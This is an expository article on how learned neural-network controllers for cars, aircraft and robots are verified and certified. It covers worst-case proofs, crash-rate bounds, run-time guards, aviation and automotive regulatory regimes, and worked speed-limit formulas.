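# Certifying the safety of learned controllers: worst-case proofs, crash-rate bounds and verified speed limits

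## What certifying a learned controller means

A learned controller is a neural network, trained from data or by trial and error, that turns measurements into commands for a machine such as a car, a drone or a spacecraft. Certifying it means establishing that the machine stays safe while the network steers it, with enough rigor that a customer or an aviation authority can rely on the result. With a conventional controller, an engineer writes the control law as a formula and can often use it to work out how the machine will move. A network's control law comes from a training algorithm, which adjusts the network's numerical weights until its commands work well in the situations included in training. Whoever certifies the machine has to start from those weights and also account for situations that nobody tried.

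### Controller, plant and closed loop

Control engineers divide an automatic machine into a controller, which reads measurements and issues commands, and a *plant*, which is everything the commands act on: the motors, the body and the surroundings that push back, as a mathematical model describes them. The state is the list of numbers that describes the plant at one moment, for instance position, heading and speed. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a program that computes guaranteed bounds for networks, write the whole arrangement in one line:

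x_next = f(x, π(x))

Here x is the current state, the controller π maps the state to a command, and the plant f maps the state and command to the next state. The controller and plant together form the *closed loop*. Each state the plant produces becomes the controller's next input, so a small error in one command can grow or die out over the following steps.

A delivery robot that controls only its speed is about the smallest case worth studying. Its state is a single number, the speed v in metres per second. Every 0.1 s the plant updates the speed by

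v_next = v + 0.1u

where the command u is an acceleration in metres per second squared. The controller is a network with one hidden unit,

u = 3 - max(0, v - 7)

and the speed limit is 10 m/s. The operation max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Up to 7 m/s the command is therefore a steady 3, and beyond that it shrinks as the speed rises. Whether it shrinks fast enough to respect the limit depends on the plant as much as on the network.

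Networks in use have the same parts, but more of them. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) studies a robot controller with nine inputs (seven laser distance readings, plus the angle and distance to the target), two layers of 16 ReLU units each, and three outputs (forward, left or right). This network is tiny by current standards, but it is already too large for anyone to work out its behaviour by reading its weights.

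### How a network replaces a control law

*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) traces the use of neural networks in control to the 1960s, with a wave of interest in the 1980s and 1990s. It attributes their return to faster hardware, free software, large datasets and standard simulation tasks. Networks with many layers can also take camera images directly as input, which classical control laws cannot do.

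Sometimes a network only has to imitate a good existing control law. Model-predictive control, for example, plans the next few seconds by solving an optimisation problem at every step. This can take too long on a small on-board computer, and a trained network can reproduce the answers much faster. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives a condition under which the network is also safe. The designer first makes the original controller robust to command errors up to a fixed size. If the network's commands then differ from the original controller's by no more than that amount at every state the machine passes through, the original guarantees of safety and stability carry over.

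When there is no control law to copy, designers use reinforcement learning, training by trial and error on a numerical reward. Amir and colleagues rewarded their robot at each step with three times the distance it had gained towards the target, minus 0.001 for the time spent. Reaching the target added 1 and hitting an obstacle subtracted 1. The training algorithm then adjusted the weights to raise the total reward. Learning is attractive because it can produce policies that are hard to obtain by classical design, according to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), but these policies come without guarantees.

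### What a high training score leaves out

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected total reward, which is the average over many runs, usually with later rewards counting for less. Rare disasters barely change this average. Counting only the final part of the reward just described, a robot that collides once in a thousand runs gets -1 instead of +1 in that run, which lowers its average by 0.002 points per run. Training therefore favours removing the collision about as much as shortening every run by two steps.

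Safe reinforcement learning is meant to correct this by limiting the harm a policy may cause, but most methods also apply the limit to the average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, propose using the average harm in the worst 10% of episodes instead. Suppose the limit is 25 units of harm per episode, and nine episodes in ten cause none while the tenth causes 200. The mean is 20, which is within the limit, but the worst tenth averages 200, so their measure catches the policy. It would still miss a crash that happens once in ten thousand episodes, because the crash would be averaged with all the other episodes in the worst tenth.

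Amir and colleagues found that robot controllers with high training scores can still be unsafe. They trained 780 networks that each succeeded in at least 96% of training runs. They then used a verifier, a program that attempts a proof over all inputs at once, to look for any sensor reading that would make the robot drive into an obstacle when it could have turned away. The verifier found one for 752 networks. When the team added three checks for endless turning on the spot, making six in all, 778 networks failed at least one. In trials on a physical robot, networks flagged in this way did misbehave.

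A single bad reading is enough to fail such a check, however, and the check doesn't measure how often that reading occurs. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports both verification results and collision rates for a simpler task, in which an agent crosses a two-dimensional arena. The five best of more than 250 policies reached the target about 95% of the time and had no collisions in 100 random trials. The verifier found unsafe inputs for all five, and in a further evaluation they collided at rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If those percentages count trials, a policy with a rate of 0.33% has a 72% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, so the clean record was weak evidence of safety.

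### Three kinds of claim

People who call a controller safe may mean that it cannot reach a bad state, that it rarely crashes, or that another component keeps it safe. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, makes a similar division between formal reachability methods, sampling-based failure analysis and run-time monitoring. Any claim of safety needs an *operating domain*, the stated conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) that the claim covers.

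A **worst-case guarantee** is a proof that a property holds for every state and disturbance in a stated set. A disturbance is an outside influence, such as a gust or a slope. For the delivery robot, the guarantee might be that its speed never exceeds 10 m/s if it starts at any speed between 0 and 7 m/s. Test runs cannot establish this because that range contains infinitely many starting speeds.

Verifiers often work with the *reachable set*, all the states that the closed loop can enter from the given starting states. Computing it exactly is usually too slow when the loop contains a network, so the verifier encloses it in a simpler shape such as a box. The box is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones. If the whole box is safe, so is the machine. If part of the box is unsafe, the proof fails, but this may be a *false alarm* caused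 only by the box being too loose. Everett points out that the looseness compounds over time because the network's outputs influence its next inputs.

Another way to prove safety is to find an *invariant set*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If the set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the machine is safe indefinitely, and the proof doesn't have to follow it step by step.

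*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines two properties that determine how useful a neural network verifier's answer is. A *sound* verifier never declares an unsafe system safe, and a *complete* verifier always reaches an answer if given enough time. Engineers can accept an incomplete verifier, which sometimes returns "unknown" but can handle larger networks. Approval from an unsound verifier doesn't prove that a system is safe, and neither does a search that finds no violations. When Amir and colleagues also searched for collisions with a fast method that follows the network's gradients towards bad inputs, it found 1,421 violations where the verifier had found 2,126.

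A worst-case guarantee covers only the specified property on the specified model, so a robot that respects its speed limit can still run into a pedestrian. A failed proof also doesn't show how often, if ever, the machine would reach the bad state. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop considered such guarantees strong but hard to obtain, because the methods scale poorly and need assumptions about the environment (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). They also worried that planning for an exaggerated worst case could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

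A **crash-rate bound** is a claim, made with stated confidence, that crashes happen less often than some rate per hour, mile or run. The usual tool is an *upper confidence bound*, which a statistical method computes from test results so that it falls below the true failure rate at most, say, 5% of the time. The 5% describes the method over many repetitions. Any single bound is either above or below the true rate, and the tester doesn't find out which.

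Testing works even on systems nobody can analyse. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, reviews methods that treat the machine as a black box in a simulator, for cases where proof is out of reach and real trials are too dangerous. Some of these methods look for any failure, some look for the most likely one, and some estimate the probability of failure. Measuring the rate of rare crashes takes an enormous number of ordinary runs, so testers may use *importance sampling*, in which they simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and reweight the results to recover the true rate.

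For controllers subject to random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) compares checking safety conditions at randomly chosen states with dividing up the whole state space. Sampling scales to larger systems, but its guarantee allows for a small set of states that violate the conditions. In work on electricity grids, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) adds that the rare inputs a test set misses may be the ones with the most severe violations. A measured crash rate also applies only to the controller and conditions tested, so a bound obtained in dry weather does not hold for rain or for a retrained network.

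Some claims are **conditional**, meaning they hold only while something else does. The delivery robot might stay under its limit as long as a separate device can cut the motor, or as long as its speedometer is accurate. Such a device is a *run-time guard*, a simple, separately checked component that overrides the learned controller when it might break a limit. Engineers also call it a shield, a safety filter or run-time assurance. Corsi and colleagues added one to their five policies, and collisions fell to zero. The guard changed between 5% and 11% of the actions, but it had to check all of them, which caused a computing overhead of 31 to 40 times.

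With a guard, an engineer can prove something about the guard without proving anything about the network. The guarantee then depends on the guard's own sensors and model of the machine, and it does not show that the network drives well. The workshop participants noted a related weakness of run-time monitoring: a monitor has no ground truth to compare with during operation.

Assumptions matter in the same way as guards. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) expresses this as a formula. In words, if the model has the guaranteed property, and the assumptions linking the model to the real machine and its environment are true, then the real machine has the property too. Without those assumptions, the guarantee applies only to the model.

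The other two kinds of claim are also conditional by that standard. A proof about the delivery robot assumes that the motor delivers exactly the commanded acceleration, and a crash rate assumes that next month's deliveries resemble the test runs. Claims differ in whether anyone has stated the condition precisely enough that a check could show it to be false. One of the surveyed papers does this for lost sensor data by requiring that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. Most are less explicit. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance and sorted them by subject. Assumptions about the mathematical model accounted for 53.8% of the labels, while sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5%. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare even where the system contained one. This imbalance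 is a concern for a learned controller that steers by camera, because much of the doubt is about the sensing.

### Certificates and certification

In research papers, a "certificate" is a mathematical object that a computer can check and whose existence implies the property in question. A *barrier certificate* is a function whose sign separates safe from unsafe states and whose value the closed loop cannot drive across zero. The equivalent for stability is a Lyapunov function, which is a kind of energy. Li, Zhong and colleagues require it to be zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step of the closed loop, so the machine has to settle. The certificate can itself be a neural network, even though training doesn't guarantee that it meets the conditions, because a sound verifier checks them afterwards and rejects any network that fails.

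Researchers use the word "certification" loosely, though. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use it for a provable guarantee on a network's individual decisions, which need not involve a plant. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) presents a "certified formal statistical safety guarantee" that comes purely from sampled trajectories. The guarantee bounds the probability that a future run scores worse than a threshold, so it is a statistical claim despite the words "certified" and "formal". A reader who sees "certified" in a title has to check whether the claim covers every state in a set or most runs from a distribution.

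Certification by an authority is a decision about a product. The workshop report names the US Federal Aviation Administration as such an authority for control systems and, in medicine, the Food and Drug Administration, which judges largely on clinical trials and statistics. An authority can therefore approve a product for which no theorem exists. It can also reject a machine whose controller has a valid barrier certificate, for instance because the model used in the proof left out the brakes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang assume that assuring the safety of AI systems requires someone accountable and regulated processes in which proofs are one tool. A *safety case* is a document that can combine the proofs, test results and assumptions into a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its operating domain.

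## What regulators and standards ask for

Before approving a machine, a regulator can ask the company for a failure rate below a fixed limit, a mathematical proof, test statistics or a safety case. Regulators in aviation, road transport and machinery combine these differently, and most of their rules predate learned controllers. Aviation regulators have done the most to adapt theirs.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

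Under paragraph 25.1309 of both the American and European rules for large aeroplanes, the more severe a failure is, the less often it may happen. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill most of the people on board, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It must be "extremely improbable", which the guidance to the rule defines as about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure, the next most severe category, and 10⁻⁵ for a major one.

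The billion comes from a short calculation. Airliners of an earlier generation had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's own systems. The rule-makers assumed that an aircraft has around 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 330 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target.

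This arithmetic doesn't work for software. Two computers running the same program share its mistakes, so an input that triggers a mistake in one will trigger it in the other. The same is true of two copies of a trained network.

Aviation authorities assign software a design assurance level (DAL) according to how severe a failure involving it would be, from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no effect on safety. The level determines how rigorously the applicant must develop and check the software. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software (ED-12C in Europe), has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. According to the standard, meeting these objectives does not establish a failure rate for the software.

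In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) cite the 10⁻⁹ figure as evidence that regulators can set measurable thresholds for complex systems, and propose that an authority fix a tolerable failure probability for AI as well. But nobody measures that figure for the software in a flight computer, which weakens the precedent. Levy and Perl also point out that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was due to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record is impressive but narrow, because it leaves out crashes in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. This happened in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, when the software pushed the nose down as specified.

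### Why a trained network fits DO-178C badly

DO-178C relies on tracing code to requirements. Engineers break each system requirement into smaller ones until each is precise enough to program, show which code implements it, and test that code against it. They must explain any code that doesn't trace to a requirement.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why engineers can't fully trace a trained network to written requirements. Much of the intended behaviour is implicit in the training data and never written as a requirement. The individual weights also have no meaning that engineers could link to requirements.

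Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, also stops being informative. A network's code is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that runs in full on every input, so one test case can reach 100% coverage. The delivery robot shows what this can miss. Suppose training had produced the controller

u = 3 - 0.5 × max(0, v - 7)

instead of u = 3 - max(0, v - 7). A test at 5 m/s and another at 8 m/s exercise both sides of the ReLU, which is as much as coverage can ask of this code. But the command now falls to zero at 13 m/s instead of 10 m/s, so the robot will break its speed limit. The mistake is in the value of a weight, which coverage doesn't measure. A test at 9.9 m/s would reveal it, since the next speed would be just over 10 m/s. With one input, an engineer can guess where to test. With nine inputs or a camera image, guessing is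 much harder.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that converting a trained network to run on an aircraft can slightly change its outputs. Engineers train networks on powerful computers with software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft, then convert them to run on a small on-board computer.

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. In SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the committee compared existing aerospace standards with machine-learning practice and concluded that the traditional methods don't provide enough confidence on their own.

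In aviation, an applicant can already replace some tests with formal analysis under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, provided that the method is sound. The supplement is optional, and it assumes conventional software with requirements to prove. An applicant who wants to use a neural network verifier this way still has to write down the property that the network must satisfy.

### EASA and learning assurance

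The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with a concept paper that it revises as the technology develops. The paper's central idea is *learning assurance*, which is planned, systematic work to show that the applicant has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also generalise to inputs absent from its training data and be robust to disturbances.

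Conventional development follows a V. Engineers go down one side from system requirements to detailed design, then up the other from tests of components to tests of the whole system. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which gives the *W-shaped process*. The applicant

1. writes requirements for the trained component and defines the conditions in which it will operate;
2. collects and checks data that represent those conditions, and divides them into training, validation and test sets;
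3. trains the network and verifies it on data kept separate from training;
4. converts the network into the software or hardware that will fly, and checks that its behaviour has survived the conversion;
5. integrates it into the aircraft system and verifies the whole in the conventional way.

Numbered objectives specify the evidence for these steps, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several of them. DM-07 and DM-08 cover data quality, including completeness and correct labels. LM-02 and LM-05 require suitable performance measures and tests on independent data. Under LM-03, the applicant must identify the training environment and, when claiming credit for it, qualify it (show that its tools are trustworthy). LM-06 covers the conversion to the on-board computer.

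LM-04 is the most mathematical, because it calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. Such a bound limits how much worse a network may perform on new data than on the data already examined. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a simple version. If a tester draws n independent test inputs from the conditions of use, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than t is at most

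exp(-2nt²)

For a margin of one percentage point (t = 0.01) and 99% confidence, n must be about 23,000. That margin may be enough for a network that recognises runway signs, but it is far too coarse to support a one-in-a-billion target. The bound also applies to errors per input, whereas the aviation target is expressed in failures per flight hour.

EASA's guidance does not require a proof that covers every input. But *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) argues that test statistics alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because applicants must show stable behaviour across the whole operating domain, including its edges. The paper's solution adds a lookup table that stores the correct answers for inputs the network gets wrong. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring formal methods and run-time monitors as acceptable evidence. An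 applicant can therefore submit a proof, but can't yet know how much weight EASA will give it.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a monitor in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. Their network locates the corners of a runway in a camera image and estimates its own uncertainty. That estimate can be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, so a separate check rejects the output if the corners don't fit the runway's known shape. Valentin and colleagues consider it an open challenge to build real systems that fulfil the proposed certification frameworks.

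#### What EASA will accept first

EASA also classifies AI applications by how much they leave to the human. At Level 1, the AI assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention. A learned controller that steers while a pilot watches and can override it would be Level 2, and one that steers an uncrewed aircraft without such supervision would be Level 3.

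Bezzecchi and colleagues report two further limits that matter more for learned control. EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning components contain no item at level A or B and are trained by offline supervised learning. In supervised learning the network learns from examples with known answers, and "offline" means it no longer changes in service. A controller trained by reinforcement learning does not qualify, however well it performs. A network that imitates a model-predictive controller could qualify, since the original controller supplies the answers, unless the network's errors could be hazardous or catastrophic.

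The second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, is the current final version. It covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA says in the foreword that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, but it can still affect a project because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document that settles how one applicant will deal with a particular issue.

A proposed third issue followed on 3 June 2026, and EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 applications. An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a new concept in the draft called net safety benefit. If an applicant can show that an AI system makes operations safer overall, they could ask for an assurance level one step lower, except where failure would have the most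 catastrophic effects, as it could in learned flight control.

#### From guidance to rules

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into regulation. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and opened it to comments for three months. Bailey (2026), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal. NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Article 108 of the Act connects those requirements to the specifications by amending the EU's basic aviation law.

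In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. It also suggested questions for authorities to ask applicants, including whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, how the applicant will notice declining performance in service, and whether the human's expected role is realistic. EASA warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

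### The FAA and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and leaves detailed rules for later. The FAA wants applicants to use existing processes wherever they work and to begin with low-criticality functions. It will consider "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, before "learning" AI, which continues to adapt.

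When existing methods don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method in an *issue paper*. Collins Aerospace used this route for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, in which a compact neural network replaced a slower algorithm. The function was at level D because it only gives advice. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training process and test results, and the FAA accepted a way of using this evidence to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the project as a success. It shows that the FAA can fit a network into its existing process, but a pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation, whereas a network that moves the control surfaces acts without giving the pilot that chance.

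EASA and the FAA would prefer an industry standard that they could recognise jointly, as they do DO-178C. The SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing one, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, though some papers still use an older number, AS6983. The draft defines a *machine-learning constituent* as one or more trained models and the data processing they need. The applicant develops this constituent under the new standard, then follows the existing standards for software, hardware and the complete system.

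According to SAE International and EUROCAE's 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the first issue of their standard covers only supervised learning without adaptation in service, up to level C. An applicant can't use it if the safety assessment results in a higher level. Reinforcement learning won't be covered before a second issue.

The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the European consultation followed in August 2025, as announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). At that time the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on what reinforcement learning would require has a target date of June 2027, so an applicant with a controller trained that way cannot expect a complete standard before then.

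The two authorities have different reservations about the draft. EASA wants it in time to support its own rulemaking. The FAA is concerned that it concentrates on how the applicant developed the network and not enough on the network that will fly. In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones;
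- how the network behaves inside and outside its intended conditions;
- the expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in the output;
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

This disagreement affects the value of a proof. Careful records of data and training can show that a team worked well, but they can't rule out a bad command from the network. A verifier examines the finished network, so its results address the FAA's concern more directly, particularly about sensitivity to small changes.

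Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center conclude from earlier studies that machine-learning systems can fit conventional development processes up to level C for selected applications, such as low-criticality airborne systems and a network that classifies runway signs. They consider the standard verification methods insufficient for levels A and B. The earlier studies are technical demonstrations, and classifying signs is an easier task than flying the aircraft.

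### Road vehicles

The car industry divides safety among several standards according to the cause of the danger. It has no equivalent of aviation's ban on learned components at the highest levels.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. For random hardware failures at ASIL D, the standard sets a target rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. As in aviation, it sets no equivalent figure for software. The manufacturer must compile a safety case, and the standard recommends, but does not require, formal verification for software at the higher levels.

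A learned controller can cause a crash even when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor wire that makes the delivery robot speed. ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", applies when every part works but the network commands too much acceleration on a slope that was missing from its training data. Manufacturers who follow it search for conditions in which a correctly working system is still dangerous, including conditions they don't yet know about. The standard requires an acceptance criterion but lets the manufacturer set its value, for instance fewer injuries per hour than human drivers cause. The manufacturer then derives a validation target from the criterion, such as a number of test hours without a hazardous event.

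ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI. It covers requirements, data, training, verification and monitoring in service, and calls for an argument that the evidence is sufficient. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. UL 4600, first issued in 2020 and now in its third edition, goes further by making the safety case the main product. It lists the topics that the safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address, but sets no maximum crash rate.

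These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. United Nations vehicle regulations, by contrast, bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and includes an unusually precise performance requirement. When another vehicle cuts in visibly ahead, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

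v_rel ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The formula allows 0.35 s of delay and then braking at 6 m/s². At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.2 s. A requirement in this form could in principle be the subject of a worst-case proof, but authorities check it through documents, track tests and drives on public roads.

A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems relies on an audited safety management system, a safety case, tests and reports from vehicles in service. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled the regulation for adoption in June 2026. UN regulations take effect only after a waiting period. For Regulation No. 157 this was about seven months, so on a similar timetable the new regulation would not be in force before January 2027.

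The EU has come closest to setting a crash rate. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles, gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. The aviation target for all of an aircraft's systems together is the same number, but it counts accidents instead of deaths. The manufacturer must still explain why the EU criterion is suitable and how the evidence supports it.

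### Machinery, robots and the AI Act

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers most industrial and mobile robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, and robots sold before then fall under the older Machinery Directive. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and works with some autonomy, its control system must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. For the delivery robot, that space might be a mapped delivery area.

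When machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess the product. Whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before sale could be disputed. The requirement also gives designers a reason to put the safety function in a conventional run-time guard, so that the learned controller doesn't perform one.

The regulation sets no failure rate. Manufacturers often show compliance through technical standards such as ISO 13849-1, which grades safety-related control systems by their probability of dangerous failure per hour. The strictest grade requires a probability below 10⁻⁷. The calculation is based mainly on hardware failures and the structure of the control system, so it doesn't measure how often a network makes bad decisions.

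The AI Act adds general duties for providers of high-risk systems, who must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. Levy and Perl object that the Act does not set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk or provide a technical method for checking whether a system meets it. Providers therefore have to justify both the threshold and the test they use.

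An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed these duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as employment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). For aircraft and road vehicles, the EU instead brings the Act's requirements into the rules for those sectors.

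### What each regime accepts

The table separates what a regime requires from what it permits. "Own criterion" means the applicant must choose a threshold and defend it.

| Regime | Status at the end of 2026 | Sets a number? | Demands a proof? | Accepts statistical evidence? | Asks for a safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft rule 25.1309 | In force | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure | No | Yes, for hardware failure rates | Safety assessment |
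| DO-178C | In use | No failure rate for software | No, but DO-333 permits one | Not as a substitute for its objectives | No, a record of objectives met |
| EASA concept paper and NPA 2025-07 | Guidance and proposed rules | Own criterion | No | Yes, with other evidence | Safety assessment and learning assurance |
| FAA roadmap and issue papers | In use, case by case | Agreed for each project | No | Yes | Evidence agreed for each project |
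| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 | Own criterion, up to level C | No | Yes, with process evidence | No, a record of objectives met |
| ISO 26262 | Published | Only for random hardware failures | No, but recommends formal methods at high levels | Yes, for hardware | Yes |
| ISO 21448 | Published | Own criterion | No | Yes | Argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
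| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Own criterion | No | Yes | Yes, an assurance argument |
| UL 4600 | Published, voluntary | Own criterion | No | Yes | Yes |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force | Performance limits, no crash rate | No | Test results | Safety documentation and audit |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | No | Yes | Safety documentation and audit |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No | No | Yes | Risk assessment and technical file |
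| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from December 2027 and August 2028 | No | No | Yes | Technical documentation |

No regime in the table demands a worst-case proof of a learned controller. In aviation, the larger obstacle is that there is no accepted way to approve a network at level A or B, even with a complete proof. An applicant could try to lower the level the network needs. ARP4754B, the standard for developing aircraft systems, allows two independent components to protect against the same catastrophic failure, with one developed to level A and the other to a level as low as C. In principle, an applicant could develop a conventional run-time guard to level A and the learned controller to level C.

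It is less certain that an authority would agree. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction merely because a network is part of a larger system. The applicant would have to show that the guard can prevent the catastrophe without the network, using sensors and software that don't fail for the same reasons as the network's. A carmaker faces no such barrier at ASIL D, but has to decide how safe the learned controller must be and persuade an assessor that the evidence supports that level of safety.

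## Writing a speed limit as a checkable property

Before anyone can prove that a controller keeps to a speed limit, someone has to write the limit as a formula. "It must not go too fast" leaves open how fast is too fast, where, and for how long. A verifier needs a statement that is either true or false of every possible run of the machine:

speed(x(t)) ≤ limit(x(t)) for every start x(0) in X₀, every disturbance in W and every time t from 0 to T

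Here x(t) is the state at time t, X₀ is the set of starting states, and W is the set of disturbances the machine must withstand. For the delivery robot, X₀ contains all speeds from 0 to 7 m/s, the limit is always 10 m/s, and there are no disturbances so far.

A speed limit is a *safety property*, which holds if every state on every trajectory is acceptable (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*). A *liveness property* instead requires every trajectory to reach a good state eventually. Engineers usually need both, because a machine could satisfy any speed limit by never moving.

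### A fixed cap

The simplest limit is a constant. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) caps the speed of one spacecraft, the deputy, at 10 m/s along each of three axes as it approaches another, the chief. The cap comes from multiplying the acceleration the thrusters can produce by the time allowed for stopping. A thrust of 1 N on a 12 kg deputy gives 0.083 m/s², so stopping from 10 m/s takes 120 s and 600 m.

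A fixed cap therefore does little to prevent collisions at close range. It suits dangers that depend only on speed, such as a robot tipping over in a bend.

### A cap that falls with distance

To prevent collisions, the limit has to depend on the distance d to the nearest obstacle. A machine that brakes at b metres per second squared from speed v stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/2b. This must be no more than d, which gives

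v ≤ √(2bd)

With b = 4 m/s² and d = 20 m, the limit is 12.6 m/s.

This assumes that the brakes act at once. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, add the time ε that may pass before the controller's next decision. In the worst case the robot accelerates at its maximum rate A throughout that time, which uses up distance and also leaves it with more speed to lose. The condition becomes

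d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

If the obstacle can approach at speed V, it covers a further V × (ε + (v + Aε)/b) before the robot stops. An error in the measured position adds directly to the required distance, and worn brakes reduce b. The table applies these corrections one after another to a robot 20 m from an obstacle.

| Assumption added | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| Brakes of 4 m/s² act at once | 12.6 m/s |
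| The robot takes 0.5 s to react, at constant speed | 10.8 m/s |
| It may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time | 9.4 m/s |
| The obstacle may approach at 1.5 m/s | 8.0 m/s |
| The measured position may be wrong by 0.5 m | 7.9 m/s |
| The brakes deliver only 80% of their rated force | 6.9 m/s |

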